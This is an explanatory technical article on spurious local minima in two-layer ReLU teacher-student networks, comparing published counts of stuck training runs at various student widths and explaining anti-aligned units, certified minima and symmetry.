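# Do extra hidden units remove spurious local minima in teacher-student networks?

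## What does it mean to say that extra hidden units remove a bad minimum?

A teacher-student problem is a controlled setting for studying how neural networks train. One network, the teacher, has fixed weights and supplies the correct output for every input. A second network, the student, starts from random weights. Gradient descent then brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's by repeatedly moving the student's weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest. Because the experimenter chooses the teacher, they know that a perfect solution exists and how large a network it takes.

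Training still often fails to reach that answer. The student settles at weights that no small change improves, although other weights would copy the teacher perfectly. In the cases researchers have simulated, this happens much less often once the student has one or two more hidden units than the teacher. This is usually described as the extra units removing the bad solutions. That description combines at least three claims, and the evidence for them differs a good deal. Distinguishing them requires some definitions.

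### The network and its loss

Most of the theory concerns one small network. The input x is a list of d numbers. Each hidden unit has a weight vector w of the same length, computes the inner product w·x, and outputs that number if it is positive and zero otherwise. This rule is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The network adds up the outputs of its hidden units, so the weights from the hidden units to the output, the readout weights, all equal 1. (Some studies train the readout weights as well.)

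The teacher has M hidden units with vectors v₁, …, v_M, and the student has K hidden units with vectors w₁, …, w_K. The letters are those of Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*. Equal width means K = M, and over-parameterisation means K greater than M. The error is the population loss,

L = ½ E[(Σᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x) − Σⱼ ReLU(vⱼ·x))²],

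where E averages over all inputs, each coordinate of x being an independent standard Gaussian number. Averaging over the whole distribution, and not over a finite sample, means that any trouble in training comes from the shape of the loss and not from a shortage of data. Some papers drop the factor ½, which doubles every loss value and moves no minimum.

A squared error cannot fall below zero. When K is at least M, the student can reach zero by copying the M teacher vectors into M of its units and setting the remaining K − M vectors to zero. The global minimum is therefore exactly 0, so a student that converges to a positive loss has not reached it. Most training problems lack such a simple test. The test fails when K is smaller than M, because the lowest achievable loss may then be positive.

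### Minima, saddles and basins

Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, dwᵢ/dt = −∂L/∂wᵢ, so the student's weights always move in the direction that lowers the loss L fastest. A local minimum is a point where no sufficiently small change of the weights lowers the loss. It is strict if every such change raises the loss, and flat if some leave it unchanged. It is spurious if another point has a lower loss, which for K ≥ M means that its own loss is above zero. Like a local minimum, a saddle has zero gradient, but the loss decreases in some direction from it.

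Extra width alone can turn strict minima into flat ones. In *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) found every global minimum for orthogonal teacher vectors of length 1. When K = M, these minima are isolated points, one for each way of pairing student units with teacher units. When K exceeds M, they form a continuous set, because two student units can share one teacher vector in any proportion. Spurious minima can also be flat. In *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, Petzka and Sminchisescu (2018) constructed some for networks with sigmoid (smooth, S-shaped) units and showed that a path leads away from them along which the loss never rises. Gradient flow has no slope to follow on the level part of that path, so the path probably helps only noisy methods.

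The basin of attraction of a minimum is the set of starting points from which training ends there. The success rate is the fraction of random starts that end at the global minimum. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a probability for a given teacher, ratio of widths and optimiser, and estimates it by training many students and finding the fraction whose loss drops below 10⁻¹⁸. The paper also notes that the teacher and the inputs determine the loss surface, including its minima and saddles, while the basins also depend on the optimiser. Saddles hardly affect the success rate, because a run is very unlikely to stop exactly on one.

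### The loss in closed form

For Gaussian inputs the average in L has an exact formula. Multiplying out the square leaves only products of two units, and for vectors w and v at an angle θ the average product is

f(w, v) = |w||v| (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π.

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, take this pair formula from a 2009 paper by Cho and Saul and write the loss as

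L = ½ Σ f(wᵢ, wⱼ) − Σ f(wᵢ, vⱼ) + ½ Σ f(vᵢ, vⱼ),

with each sum running over all pairs of the kind shown. Only lengths and angles enter. It is therefore enough to know the overlaps, meaning the inner products of student vectors with each other (Q) and with teacher vectors (R), and Huang and colleagues follow training through these numbers alone.

Differentiating gives the motion of a single student unit under gradient flow:

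dwᵢ/dt = −½wᵢ + Σⱼ g(wᵢ, vⱼ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ g(wᵢ, wⱼ), where g(w, v) = (|v| sin θ · w/|w| + (π − θ) v) / 2π.

Every teacher vector pulls the unit towards itself, every other student unit pushes it away according to the same formula, and the term −½wᵢ shrinks it. The pull from a teacher vector v has a component along v with weight (π − θ)/2π, which is one half when the unit and v align and zero when they point in opposite directions. A teacher vector has little effect on a student unit that points away from it.

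The smallest case has one teacher unit and one student unit. If both have length 1, then f(w, w) = f(v, v) = ½ and the loss is 0.5 − f(w, v). If the student can also change its length, the length that minimizes the loss at a given angle is 2f, where f is computed for unit vectors, and the loss there is 0.25 − f².

| Angle between student and teacher | Loss at length 1 | Best length | Loss at best length |
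|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (aligned) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| 90° | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 135° | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.249 |
| 180° (opposed) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

At length 1, the slope of the loss in θ is (π − θ) sin θ / 2π, which is positive between 0° and 180°, so turning the unit towards the teacher always lowers the loss. The one exception is a unit pointing exactly away from the teacher. The gradient does not turn it, and it shrinks to zero, where the loss is 0.25. The zero vector is not a minimum, because growing the unit slightly in almost any direction lowers the loss. Safran and colleagues accordingly describe the case M = K = 1 as having no spurious minimum, only a saddle at the origin, where the loss has a kink.

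Even this case depends on having infinite data. Sandbrink and colleagues trained the single unit on a finite dataset and gave it a trainable bias (a constant added before the ReLU) and a trainable readout weight. Students that started at too wide an angle from the teacher turned away from it, and their kinks moved beyond the range of the data.

With more than one hidden unit, the student vectors also push on each other, and this can create spurious minima. Safran and Shamir gave a computer-assisted proof that such minima exist when the student and teacher both have M hidden units, for every M from 6 to 20, if the teacher vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. At such a minimum, all the pulls and pushes cancel, but the loss is still positive.

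### Three claims behind one phrase

In the strongest sense, "remove" can mean *absence*, where the loss has no spurious local minimum anywhere at student width K. *Destabilisation* concerns one point at a time. A spurious minimum of the narrower network becomes a saddle when the same function is written in a wider network, for example by adding a unit with zero weights or splitting one unit into two. *Better odds* describes training rather than the loss surface, and means that a smaller share of random starts ends in a spurious minimum at width K than at width M.

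A network can still have spurious minima after an added unit destabilises one family of them, because another family can survive. Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, proved that one added unit turns the most symmetric family of spurious minima into saddles. A less symmetric family still contains minima at K = M + 1 when M is at least 8, and disappears only when a second unit is added. The wider network can also have minima that the narrower one lacked. Safran and colleagues, who proved destabilisation under a condition on the lengths of the student vectors, acknowledge that new minima may form when K exceeds M, and Huang and colleagues report spurious minima at K = M + 1 that cannot be produced by padding an equal-width solution.

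Destabilising a minimum also doesn't guarantee better odds of reaching a global minimum, because runs that would have ended there may end at another bad minimum instead. In Huang and colleagues' simulations with M = 17, adding one unit cut the share of runs ending in one family of minima from 27.52% to zero, but the share ending in another rose from 7.55% to 8.99%. The overall odds improved a great deal in that experiment, but not only because the first family disappeared.

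Extra hidden units can make training less likely to get stuck at a bad minimum without removing that minimum. In an early example with M = 8, Safran and Shamir found that 12.6% of 1,000 runs got stuck at K = 8 and 0.1%, a single run, at K = 9. They then certified that this one run had stopped next to a strict spurious minimum. The loss curves upwards in every direction there, so training converges to it from any start close enough, and a Gaussian random start has some positive chance of being that close. If the single run had gone elsewhere, the table would have shown no failures at K = 9, but the minimum would still have been there. A result of no failures in 1,000 runs puts the failure rate below roughly 0.3% with 95% confidence, but it cannot settle whether a bad minimum exists.

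Training can also become more likely to succeed even if no bad minimum is destabilised. Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* that, once a network is wide enough, the probability of starting within a fixed small distance of a global minimum grows with width. Sandbrink and colleagues raised success rates by changing the optimiser, speeding up the readout weights relative to the rest of the network, which leaves every minimum where it was.

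Absence is more closely tied to the other two. If width K has no spurious minimum, then no bad minimum of the narrower network can have survived the widening, and no run can end in one. Absence holds without the other two only where the narrower network had no bad minimum to remove, as with M = 1. It still does not guarantee that training works, since a run can spend a very long time near saddles. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) cautions that its theorems about the landscape do not imply that any particular algorithm converges. The paper also shows that widening does not always achieve absence, since the loss for one three-unit teacher in the plane has a spurious minimum at every student width from three upwards.

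### Wide compared with what?

Practitioners more often use "over-parameterised" in a second sense, to describe a network with many parameters relative to the number of training examples. Huang and colleagues note this difference and measure width against the teacher. Sareen and colleagues likewise call a network over-parameterised when it is wider than the target function requires. The word "mild" also varies in meaning. Safran and colleagues use it to mean one or two units more than the teacher has, but Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*, use it for networks fitted to a finite dataset.

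The population loss in effect uses an infinite sample, so every finite student is narrow relative to its data, however far K exceeds M. Theorems about networks that are wide relative to their data therefore do not apply here. Many of them also require enormous widths. According to *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019), the proofs that gradient descent succeeds in ultra-wide networks need a number of units that grows at least as the sixth power of the number of examples, or roughly 10¹⁸ units for a thousand examples. Even networks that are wide relative to their data can have bad minima. The review *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a counterexample with sigmoid units, in which any three or more distinct one-dimensional inputs can be given labels that produce a sub-optimal local minimum, however wide the network.

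*On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) already uses both meanings. Its theoretical remark compares the number of hidden units with the number of training examples. If there are at least as many units as examples, random hidden weights will generally give the examples linearly independent patterns of activity, so fitting only the readout weights is a convex problem with no bad minima. The paper's experiment compares the student's width with the teacher's. A random ReLU network with 60 hidden units labelled random 150-dimensional inputs, and students with 60, 120, 240 and 480 units were trained on them by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. The wider students converged much faster, but this doesn't show whether the narrow ones were stuck at bad minima or just learning slowly.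 Finding out would require training many students to convergence and counting how many end at bad minima.

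## How often does training get stuck at each width?

Two groups have counted how often training gets stuck in the network defined above, with readout weights fixed at 1 and M orthogonal teacher vectors of length 1. Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent 1,000 times for every pair of widths with M ≤ K ≤ 20. Huang and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs per pair, for M from 6 to 20 with K = M and for M from 8 to 19 with K = M + 1. In both studies, failures become more common as the teacher grows, and one extra student unit prevents many of them, though the two groups disagree about how many.

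### How each group counted

Safran and Shamir gave the inputs M coordinates, so the teacher vectors span the whole input space. They drew each starting coordinate of the student vectors from a Gaussian with variance 1/M, so these vectors typically started with length about 1. Gradient descent used a step size of 0.1 and stopped once the gradient for each unit had length at most 10⁻⁹. They set aside runs that ended with a loss below 0.001 as probable successes. No run ended with a loss between 0.001 and 0.01, so the exact cut-off hardly matters.

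The remaining runs had average losses between 0.016 and 0.038, depending on the widths. Even these stuck students had learned most of the teacher's function. For M = 17, a student that always gave the best constant output would have a loss of about 2.9, roughly a hundred times the average loss of a stuck run at equal width (0.027).

A tiny gradient does not prove that a run has reached a minimum, because the gradient is also tiny near a saddle. Safran and Shamir therefore tested each stopping point using three numbers: the length ε of the gradient, the smallest curvature λ of the loss in any direction, and a bound B on the third derivative nearby. At a distance t from the stopping point, in any direction, the loss exceeds its value at that point by at least

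t (λt/2 − Bt²/6 − ε).

If ε is small enough compared with λ and B, this is positive at some small distance r. The loss is then higher everywhere on a sphere of radius r than at its centre, so there must be a local minimum inside the sphere. A further bound, on how quickly the loss can change, shows that the loss at this minimum is above zero. The calculations used arithmetic with guaranteed precision to exclude rounding errors, and every certified minimum lay within 2 × 10⁻⁶ of the stopping point. The test failed for a few runs (0.1% at M = 15 and K = 16, 2.4% at M = 17 and K = 18, and 0.9% at M = K = 20), which are left out of the counts of stuck runs.

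Huang and colleagues tracked only the overlaps, which for K = 18 and M = 17 means 306 student-teacher numbers and 171 student-student numbers. Under gradient flow, the overlap between student unit i and teacher unit n changes at the rate

dRᵢₙ/dt = E[1(wᵢ·x > 0) · (vₙ·x) · (teacher output − student output)],

up to a constant learning rate. The factor 1(wᵢ·x > 0) equals 1 for inputs that activate unit i and 0 for all others. A similar equation governs Q. Like the loss, these averages have exact formulas, so a computer can integrate the equations without drawing any data. The authors also trained an actual network and found that its loss and overlaps followed the equations closely. Their student weights started as standard Gaussian numbers, which after the paper's scaling again gives a typical length of 1.

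*Mean-Field Analysis of Loss Landscapes in Overparameterized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Huang, 2026), a master's thesis based on the same simulations, describes how the runs were classified. A run with a final loss below 0.001 counts as a global minimum. A run with a higher loss counts as a local minimum if no overlap is changing faster than 0.001 per unit of time, and otherwise as neither. The longest runs took 10 million steps at K = M and 12 million at K = M + 1.

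Huang and colleagues' test is much looser than Safran and Shamir's. An overlap drifting at just under 0.001 per unit of time would change by almost 1 over a thousand units, enough to take a student unit from no overlap with a teacher vector to matching it. Some of the runs they count as local minima may still have been moving.

The table compares the counts for four teachers. "Unsettled" runs are those that Huang and colleagues classed as neither kind of minimum.

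| M | K | Stuck, Safran and Shamir | Stuck, Huang and colleagues | Unsettled, Huang and colleagues | Success, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 12.6% | 13.16% | 0.75% | 86.09% |
| 8 | 9 | 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.19% | 99.74% |
| 12 | 12 | 58.5% | 54.62% | 0.26% | 45.12% |
| 12 | 13 | 0.3% | 5.74% | 2.84% | 91.42% |
| 17 | 17 | 89.7% | 86.79% | 0.03% | 13.18% |
| 17 | 18 | 20.9% | 36.88% | 5.62% | 57.50% |
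| 19 | 19 | 93.4% | 92.54% | 0.08% | 7.38% |
| 19 | 20 | 49.1% | 51.46% | 4.30% | 44.24% |

### One extra unit helps less as the teacher grows

When student and teacher have equal width, the success rate in Huang and colleagues' runs falls from 98.8% at M = 6 to 5.2% at M = 20. Safran and Shamir found no stuck runs below M = 6, but 94% of runs got stuck at M = 20. Success also fell with M in Sandbrink and colleagues' experiments, which used two-dimensional inputs, teachers of 2 to 16 units, and students with trainable biases and readout weights. The trend is therefore not limited to orthogonal teachers or fixed readout weights.

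One extra unit nearly eliminates failures for small teachers but not for large ones. In Safran and Shamir's counts, it reduces the share of stuck runs by a factor of about 200 at M = 12, about 4 at M = 17 and slightly less than 2 at M = 19. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the success rate with one extra unit (K = M + 1) falls from 99.7% at M = 8 to 44.2% at M = 19.

The success curves for equal width and for one extra student unit have similar shapes, but the second is shifted towards larger teachers. At equal width, the success rate drops below one half between teacher widths M = 11 and M = 12. With one extra unit, it does so between M = 18 and M = 19, so the teacher can be about seven units wider before more than half the runs fail.

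The next table uses these counts to show how many extra units it takes to reach a 95% success rate. For Safran and Shamir, it treats every run not certified as stuck as a success.

| Extra units (K − M) | Largest M meeting the target, Safran and Shamir | Largest M meeting the target, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 13 | 10 |
| 2 | 18 (largest tested) | 17 (only teacher tabulated) |

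The surplus needed for reliable training appears to grow with the teacher's width, M. One extra unit is enough for a teacher with 8 units, but training still gets stuck about half the time for a teacher with 19. Three levels of surplus are too few to show whether the requirement grows in proportion to M or more slowly, and neither group tabulated a case where two extra units are clearly too few.

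The one hint of such a case comes from Huang and colleagues, who also tracked the loss of 1,000 runs each at K = 20, 21 and 22 for a teacher with M = 20. They report that some runs got caught at high loss at all three widths and that more escaped as K rose, but they give no percentages. If the runs caught at K = 22 were permanently stuck, failures at K = M + 2 are common enough at M = 20 to appear in a thousand runs.

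Other work on width provides little data on how often training gets stuck. Sareen and colleagues' theorem about starting points does not give a success rate for a particular K, and their experiments measure loss curvature and convergence speed. Sandbrink and colleagues cite earlier work in which students twice as wide as the teacher still rarely matched certain hard teachers, so the surpluses in the table should not be generalized to all teachers.

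### Why the counts differ at K = M + 1

Huang and colleagues say their proportions closely agree with Safran and Shamir's, which is mostly right at equal width. The largest gap is at M = 13, where Safran and Shamir found 73% of runs stuck and Huang and colleagues found 63.9%. Most of the other gaps are four percentage points or less.

With one extra unit, the two studies disagree at M = 12 and M = 17. At M = 12, Huang and colleagues' rate of 5.74% would mean about 57 stuck runs in a thousand, but Safran and Shamir found 3. At M = 17, Huang and colleagues' rate of 36.9% would mean about 369, but Safran and Shamir found 209. Chance typically moves a count of that size by about 15. Adding the runs that Safran and Shamir could not certify raises their rate at M = 17 to 23.3%, which is still far below 36.9%. The two studies agree at M = 8, and the difference at M = 19 is small enough to be chance.

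At equal width, Safran and Shamir's runs got stuck slightly more often than the other study's for most teachers from M = 12 upwards. At K = M + 1, they got stuck less often. A difference in set-up that made training harder at both widths in one study would not produce both results.

**Starting overlaps.** The most obvious difference between Safran and Shamir's setup and Huang and colleagues' is the input dimension d. In Safran and Shamir's runs, d equals M, and a student vector's starting overlap with a teacher vector has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√M, or 0.24 at M = 17. For weights drawn in d dimensions on Huang and colleagues' scale, the standard deviation is 1/√d, which is only 0.036 at d = 784, the largest dimension they mention.

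These small differences, which exist only because the dimension is finite, determine where a run ends. In the limit of infinite dimension, every student vector would start with length exactly 1 and no overlap with any other vector. All runs would then be identical, and nothing would cause the student units to specialise in different teacher units. Neither the paper nor the thesis states the dimension used for the tabulated counts.

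Safran and Shamir proved that each minimum they certified remains a minimum when the inputs gain extra coordinates and the student vectors gain matching zeros. Adding input dimensions therefore would not remove these minima, but it could change the share of starting points that lead to them.

The closest evidence, from Sandbrink and colleagues, does not favour this explanation. With M = 4, their success rates rose as the input dimension increased from 2 to 16. If the same held here, Huang and colleagues' higher-dimensional runs should have got stuck less often than Safran and Shamir's, but at K = M + 1 they got stuck more often.

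Their results on starting overlap do not settle the matter either. They matched student units to teacher units in the most favourable way and added up the overlaps. This sum predicted better than chance which runs would succeed. But the failures it predicted included those in which a unit's kink leaves the range of the data, which cannot happen with Gaussian inputs because their range is unlimited. For failures in which every kink stays inside the range, the kind that can still occur with Gaussian inputs, the prediction was no better than chance.

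Huang and colleagues varied the dimension, using 196, 392 and 784. The peaks in the distribution of final losses became broader at lower dimensions but stayed centred on the same values. However, they did not test d = 17, their random teachers were no longer exactly orthogonal, and they did not report how the success rate changed. Whether dimension or starting overlaps cause the disagreement is therefore untested. A test would be easy because the overlap equations are exact in any dimension. One could start them from weights drawn with d = M and measure the success rate again.

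Huang and colleagues' looser stopping test is at least as plausible a cause. At equal width, at most 0.75% of their runs stopped before settling, but with K = M + 1, that share rises to 6.5% at M = 15. Other runs with the extra unit may have slowed enough to be counted as local minima while still heading toward zero loss. Safran and Shamir's runs don't have this ambiguity because they continued until the gradient was negligible.

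A separate tally of runs at M = 17 and K = 18 fits this suspicion. In it, 21.9% of runs fall under the types of local minimum that Huang and colleagues list, close to Safran and Shamir's 20.9%. Another 18.8% are listed under neither those types nor the global minimum. Some of these may be at other types of minimum, since the paper shows examples, and some may be unfinished. Running them longer and checking the curvature where they stop would distinguish the two cases. Even with this explanation, it is unclear why the gap closes at M = 19, where 4.3% of runs were still unsettled.

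Until someone repeats the counts, the safest estimate is that between a fifth and two fifths of runs get stuck when the teacher has 17 hidden units and the student has one more.

### Two extra units

Safran and Shamir found no stuck run at any pair with K ≥ M + 2. Their grid has 171 such pairs and 171,000 runs across them, but most of the pairs have small teachers, for which training rarely gets stuck even at equal width. Only 21 have a teacher of 13 units or more, and each pair was run only 1,000 times.

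With a thousand runs here, seeing no failures can rule out only failure rates above about 0.3% at 95% confidence, since (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, a thousand runs would show no failures 37% of the time.

Safran and Shamir probably missed local minima at M = 9 with one extra unit. They found none there, but certified minima at M = 8 and at every M from 10 to 19. It would be odd for the minima to disappear for that one teacher, and Huang and colleagues report that 0.75% of their runs in that setting ended at local minima.

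Huang and colleagues, with a larger sample, also found failures at K = M + 2. For M = 17 and K = 19, 99.63% of their runs reached the global minimum and 0.36% ended at local minima, or 36 runs in 10,000. At that rate, Safran and Shamir had about a 3% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 runs. The two results are just about compatible, though they differ in the same direction as at K = M + 1.

In a comparison of training methods, the same paper gives a second, very different figure for this pair, a 77.50% success rate for plain gradient descent. The three sets of figures for M = 17 follow.

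| Where Huang and colleagues report it | K = 17 | K = 18 | K = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tally by type of minimum | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| Comparison of training methods | 13.25% | 64.18% | 77.50% |
| Counts across all widths | 13.18% | 57.50% | not given |

Each figure comes from 10,000 runs, so chance should move it by about half a percentage point at most. The figures agree for K = 17 but differ by up to 6.7 points for K = 18. Unfinished runs may also explain this difference. If all the unfinished runs in the counts across widths had succeeded, the success rate in those counts would have risen from 57.50% to 63.1%, close to the highest figure.

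No such adjustment reconciles the two figures for K = 19. An earlier cut-off in the comparison of methods could have left slow runs short of zero loss, but it should also have lowered the figure for K = 18, which is the highest of the three. If 22.5% of runs really got stuck at K = 19, Safran and Shamir's thousand successes would have been practically impossible. The tally by type also accounts for 99.99% of its runs, so it can't be missing a fifth of them. The 99.63% figure is much better supported.

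Huang's thesis, dated June 2026, repeats the 99.63% figure but omits the comparison containing the 77.50% figure. It supports the higher figure without mentioning the conflict or explaining the lower one.

The paper's text also overstates the benefit of the first extra unit. It describes K = M + 1 as having "nearly all trajectories converging to zero loss" in the runs at M = 17, but its own figures for those runs are all below 65%. The description fits K = M + 2. The corresponding passage in the thesis claims only that one extra unit greatly enlarges the basin of attraction of the global minimum, and that solutions with nonzero loss still occur.

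## What does a stuck network look like?

The smallest stuck network that Safran and Shamir found has six hidden units, as many as its teacher. Three of their 1,000 runs at K = M = 6 failed, all stopping at the same solution apart from the numbering of the units, with a loss of about 0.025. Five of the student units each nearly copy a teacher vector. The sixth should copy the remaining one, v₁, but points largely away from it. This unit is anti-aligned, meaning it has a negative overlap with its paired teacher vector.

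| | Overlap with its own teacher vector | Overlap with v₁ | Overlap with each remaining teacher vector | Length | Angle to its own teacher vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aligned unit | −0.6015 | −0.6015 (its own) | 0.2245 | 0.78 | 140° |
| Each of the other five | 0.9867 | 0.3080 | −0.0504 | 1.04 | 18° |

The other five units all lean towards v₁, with an overlap of 0.3080 each. No single unit is right, but the six overlaps with each teacher vector add up to nearly 1, the total in a perfect copy. The sum is −0.6015 + 5 × 0.3080 = 0.94 for v₁ and 0.2245 + 0.9867 − 4 × 0.0504 = 1.01 for each of the other teacher vectors.

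### How the other units compensate

These totals matter because ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, so a network's output is half of (w₁ + … + w_K)·x plus half of the sum of the absolute values |wᵢ·x|. The first part depends only on the sum of the weight vectors, and the second stays the same when a vector is reversed. If a unit equals −v₁ instead of v₁, its absolute-value part is still correct, and its only error is the linear function −v₁·x.

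If the other five units matched their teacher vectors exactly, this error would give a loss of 0.5. Instead, they lean towards v₁, which supplies most of the missing linear function and reduces the loss to 0.025. Only 0.0005 of that comes from the small mismatch left in the sum of the vectors. The rest comes from the absolute values, which the five units no longer match exactly because they lean.

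On inputs with v₁·x > 0, leaning raises the output of the five units, which makes up for the anti-aligned unit being mostly inactive there. On inputs with v₁·x < 0, the teacher's first unit outputs zero, but leaning still lowers the output of the five units. The anti-aligned unit is active on most of these inputs and makes up the difference. The output would be too low on the negative side if the anti-aligned unit shrank or turned round, and too low on the positive side if the five units leaned less. Huang and colleagues call this a compensation mechanism and argue that it keeps the anti-aligned unit from flipping back.

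The gradient-flow formula for a single unit shows how the forces balance. The table lists each contribution to the anti-aligned unit's motion along v₁. Positive numbers mean motion towards v₁.

| Source | Contribution along v₁ |
|---|---|
| The term −½w, which shrinks the unit | +0.301 |
| The five other student units | +0.252 |
| The teacher vector v₁ | +0.032 |
| The five other teacher vectors | −0.585 |

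The sum is zero to within rounding. The pull from v₁ is very weak because the unit points so far away from it. Part of the pull from each of the other teacher vectors lengthens the unit in the direction it already points, which here is away from v₁.

Totals close to 1 also occur beyond this example. *Symmetry & critical points for a model shallow neural network* (Arjevani and Field, 2020) gradually changes the ReLU into a straight line by raising its slope for negative inputs. At the linear end, the gradient is zero exactly when the student vectors add up to the same sum as the teacher vectors. The paper follows solutions from there back to the ReLU and finds that they barely move. In one six-unit solution, every unit is anti-aligned with its own teacher vector, with an overlap of −0.6606 at the linear end and −0.6634 at the ReLU end. Its overlap with each of the other teacher vectors is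 0.3321 at the linear end and 0.3307 at the ReLU end.

Changing the activation tests this explanation. The error function, an S-shaped activation, has no absolute-value part, so reversing a unit flips its whole output and leaves a nonlinear error, which should be much harder for leaning units to cancel. Huang and colleagues trained students with K = M = 12, holding the length of every student vector fixed. Anti-aligned units appeared with a leaky ReLU, which has a slope of 0.01 for negative inputs, but not with the error function. They tried only a few random starts with the error function, so the result supports the explanation but does not confirm it.

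### Proving that a minimum is there

Safran and Shamir applied the same test to the six-unit stopping point as to their other stuck runs, and proved that a local minimum lies close to it. The test uses the gradient's length ε, the smallest curvature λ and the third-derivative bound B to show that the loss is higher everywhere on a small sphere around the stopping point than at the point itself. They bounded λ and B rigorously.

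The smallest curvature λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, here a 36 × 36 matrix of second derivatives. Safran and Shamir approximated the eigenvalues with ordinary computer arithmetic, used exact arithmetic to bound the error, and subtracted that bound from the smallest approximate eigenvalue. This shows that λ is at least 0.004699.

B depends on the size of the region considered, which depends on B. To avoid this circularity, they computed B for a ball with a radius one thousandth the length of the longest student vector, then checked that the region they needed was smaller.

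If 25Bε is at most 9λ², a local minimum lies within distance r = (3λ − √(9λ² − 25Bε)) / 2B. For very small ε, r is about 2ε/λ. Here r is 1.12 × 10⁻⁷.

The loss changes so little over this distance that the minimum must have a loss of at least 0.02508, which makes it spurious. Because the ReLU has a kink, the third derivative does not exist where a student vector is zero or where two of them coincide. Safran and Shamir therefore also checked that the ball contains no such point.

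They repeated the calculation at other widths and proved the theorem for every K = M from 6 to 20. A corollary extends it from orthogonal to random teachers. If the teacher vectors are drawn from a d-dimensional Gaussian, spurious minima exist with probability at least 1 − exp(−Ω(d)), so the chance of an exception shrinks exponentially as d grows. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal and nearly equal in length, so after rotation and scaling the loss surface differs only slightly from the orthogonal one. The loss on the sphere is strictly higher than at the centre, and it stays higher if the change in the surface is small enough. The corollary doesn't specify how large d has to be.

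### Why the final losses fall on discrete levels

Larger teachers allow more than one anti-aligned unit. Huang and colleagues classify stuck networks by the number of these units, k₁, and describe each network through its overlaps R and Q. Under gradient flow, each entry of R changes at a rate given by a single average over inputs. Writing Δ for the teacher's output minus the student's, the rate for Q is the sum of two such averages,

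dQᵢₖ/dt = E[1(wᵢ·x > 0)(wₖ·x)Δ] + E[1(wₖ·x > 0)(wᵢ·x)Δ],

up to a constant learning rate. Multiplying out Δ leaves averages over three jointly Gaussian numbers a, b and c. Writing ⟨bc⟩ for the average of b times c, each of them equals

E[1(a > 0) b ReLU(c)] = (1/2π) [⟨bc⟩ arccos(−⟨ac⟩/√(⟨aa⟩⟨cc⟩)) + (⟨ab⟩/⟨aa⟩) √(⟨aa⟩⟨cc⟩ − ⟨ac⟩²)].

Every bracketed average is an entry of Q or R, or an inner product of two teacher vectors. The equations are therefore closed, meaning the current overlaps alone determine how the overlaps change. The overlaps' rates of change must all be zero at a minimum, which gives 442 equations for K = M = 17.

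The pattern in the six-unit example reduces this number to eleven if all anti-aligned units are alike and all aligned units are alike. R then contains only six different numbers, because each kind of unit has one overlap with its own teacher vector, one with the teacher vectors of other units of its kind, and one with those of the opposite kind. Q contains five, namely a squared length for each kind, an overlap between units within each kind, and an overlap between the two kinds. If the units are ordered by kind, both matrices divide into four blocks.

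Huang and colleagues took this block form from their simulations. After they reordered the units, the squared lengths of the student vectors fell into two clusters, in roughly the proportions expected from k₁. They solved the eleven equations numerically for different values of k₁ and computed the loss of each solution. The predicted losses match the peaks in the distribution of final losses from 10,000 runs at K = M = 17.

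The loss levels are discrete because the certified equal-width minima are strict, so none of them lies on a continuous path of minima along which the loss gradually changes. Renumbering the hidden units produces many more minima, but they all have exactly the same loss. A different loss level requires a different kind of solution, usually one with another value of k₁, which is a whole number.

The block form is still an assumption. In the tally by type at M = 17, 3.85% of runs fall outside k₁ = 0 to 4. Some of these may have more anti-aligned units, but no one has proved that every spurious minimum has blocks. Arjevani and Field's broader conjecture about the symmetry of these minima is also unproved.

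### What symmetry explains

Renumbering the student units does not change the loss, and neither does renumbering the teacher vectors if they are orthogonal and of equal length. There are M! × M! combinations of the two. At the perfect solution, where unit i copies teacher vector i, R stays the same only if both sides are renumbered in the same way, which is true of M! combinations. With k₁ anti-aligned units, the renumbering must also exchange anti-aligned units only with each other, so k₁! × (M − k₁)! combinations leave R unchanged.

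Stuck networks thus keep much, but not all, of the perfect solution's symmetry. Arjevani and Field named this pattern in their earlier paper, *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models* (2019), which also reports similar patterns in experiments with leaky ReLU, with softplus (a smooth version of the ReLU) and with a few fully connected layers.

Less symmetric solutions have more copies. The number of copies is the total number of combinations divided by the number that leave the solution unchanged. This gives M! copies of the perfect solution and M! × M!/(k₁!(M − k₁)!) copies of a solution with k₁ anti-aligned units. With six units, there are 720 copies of the perfect solution and 4,320 copies of the bad minimum.

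Symmetry also makes large networks tractable. The gradient at a symmetric point has the same symmetry as the point, so a search for points with zero gradient can be limited to matrices with that symmetry. Such a matrix has five free numbers for k₁ = 1 and six for k₁ = 2 or 3, however large M is. Arjevani and Field used this in *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) to calculate the overlaps and losses as series in powers of 1/√M, valid for M ≥ 9. They also let the readout weights train, which at these minima adds only the freedom to scale a unit up and its readout weight down.

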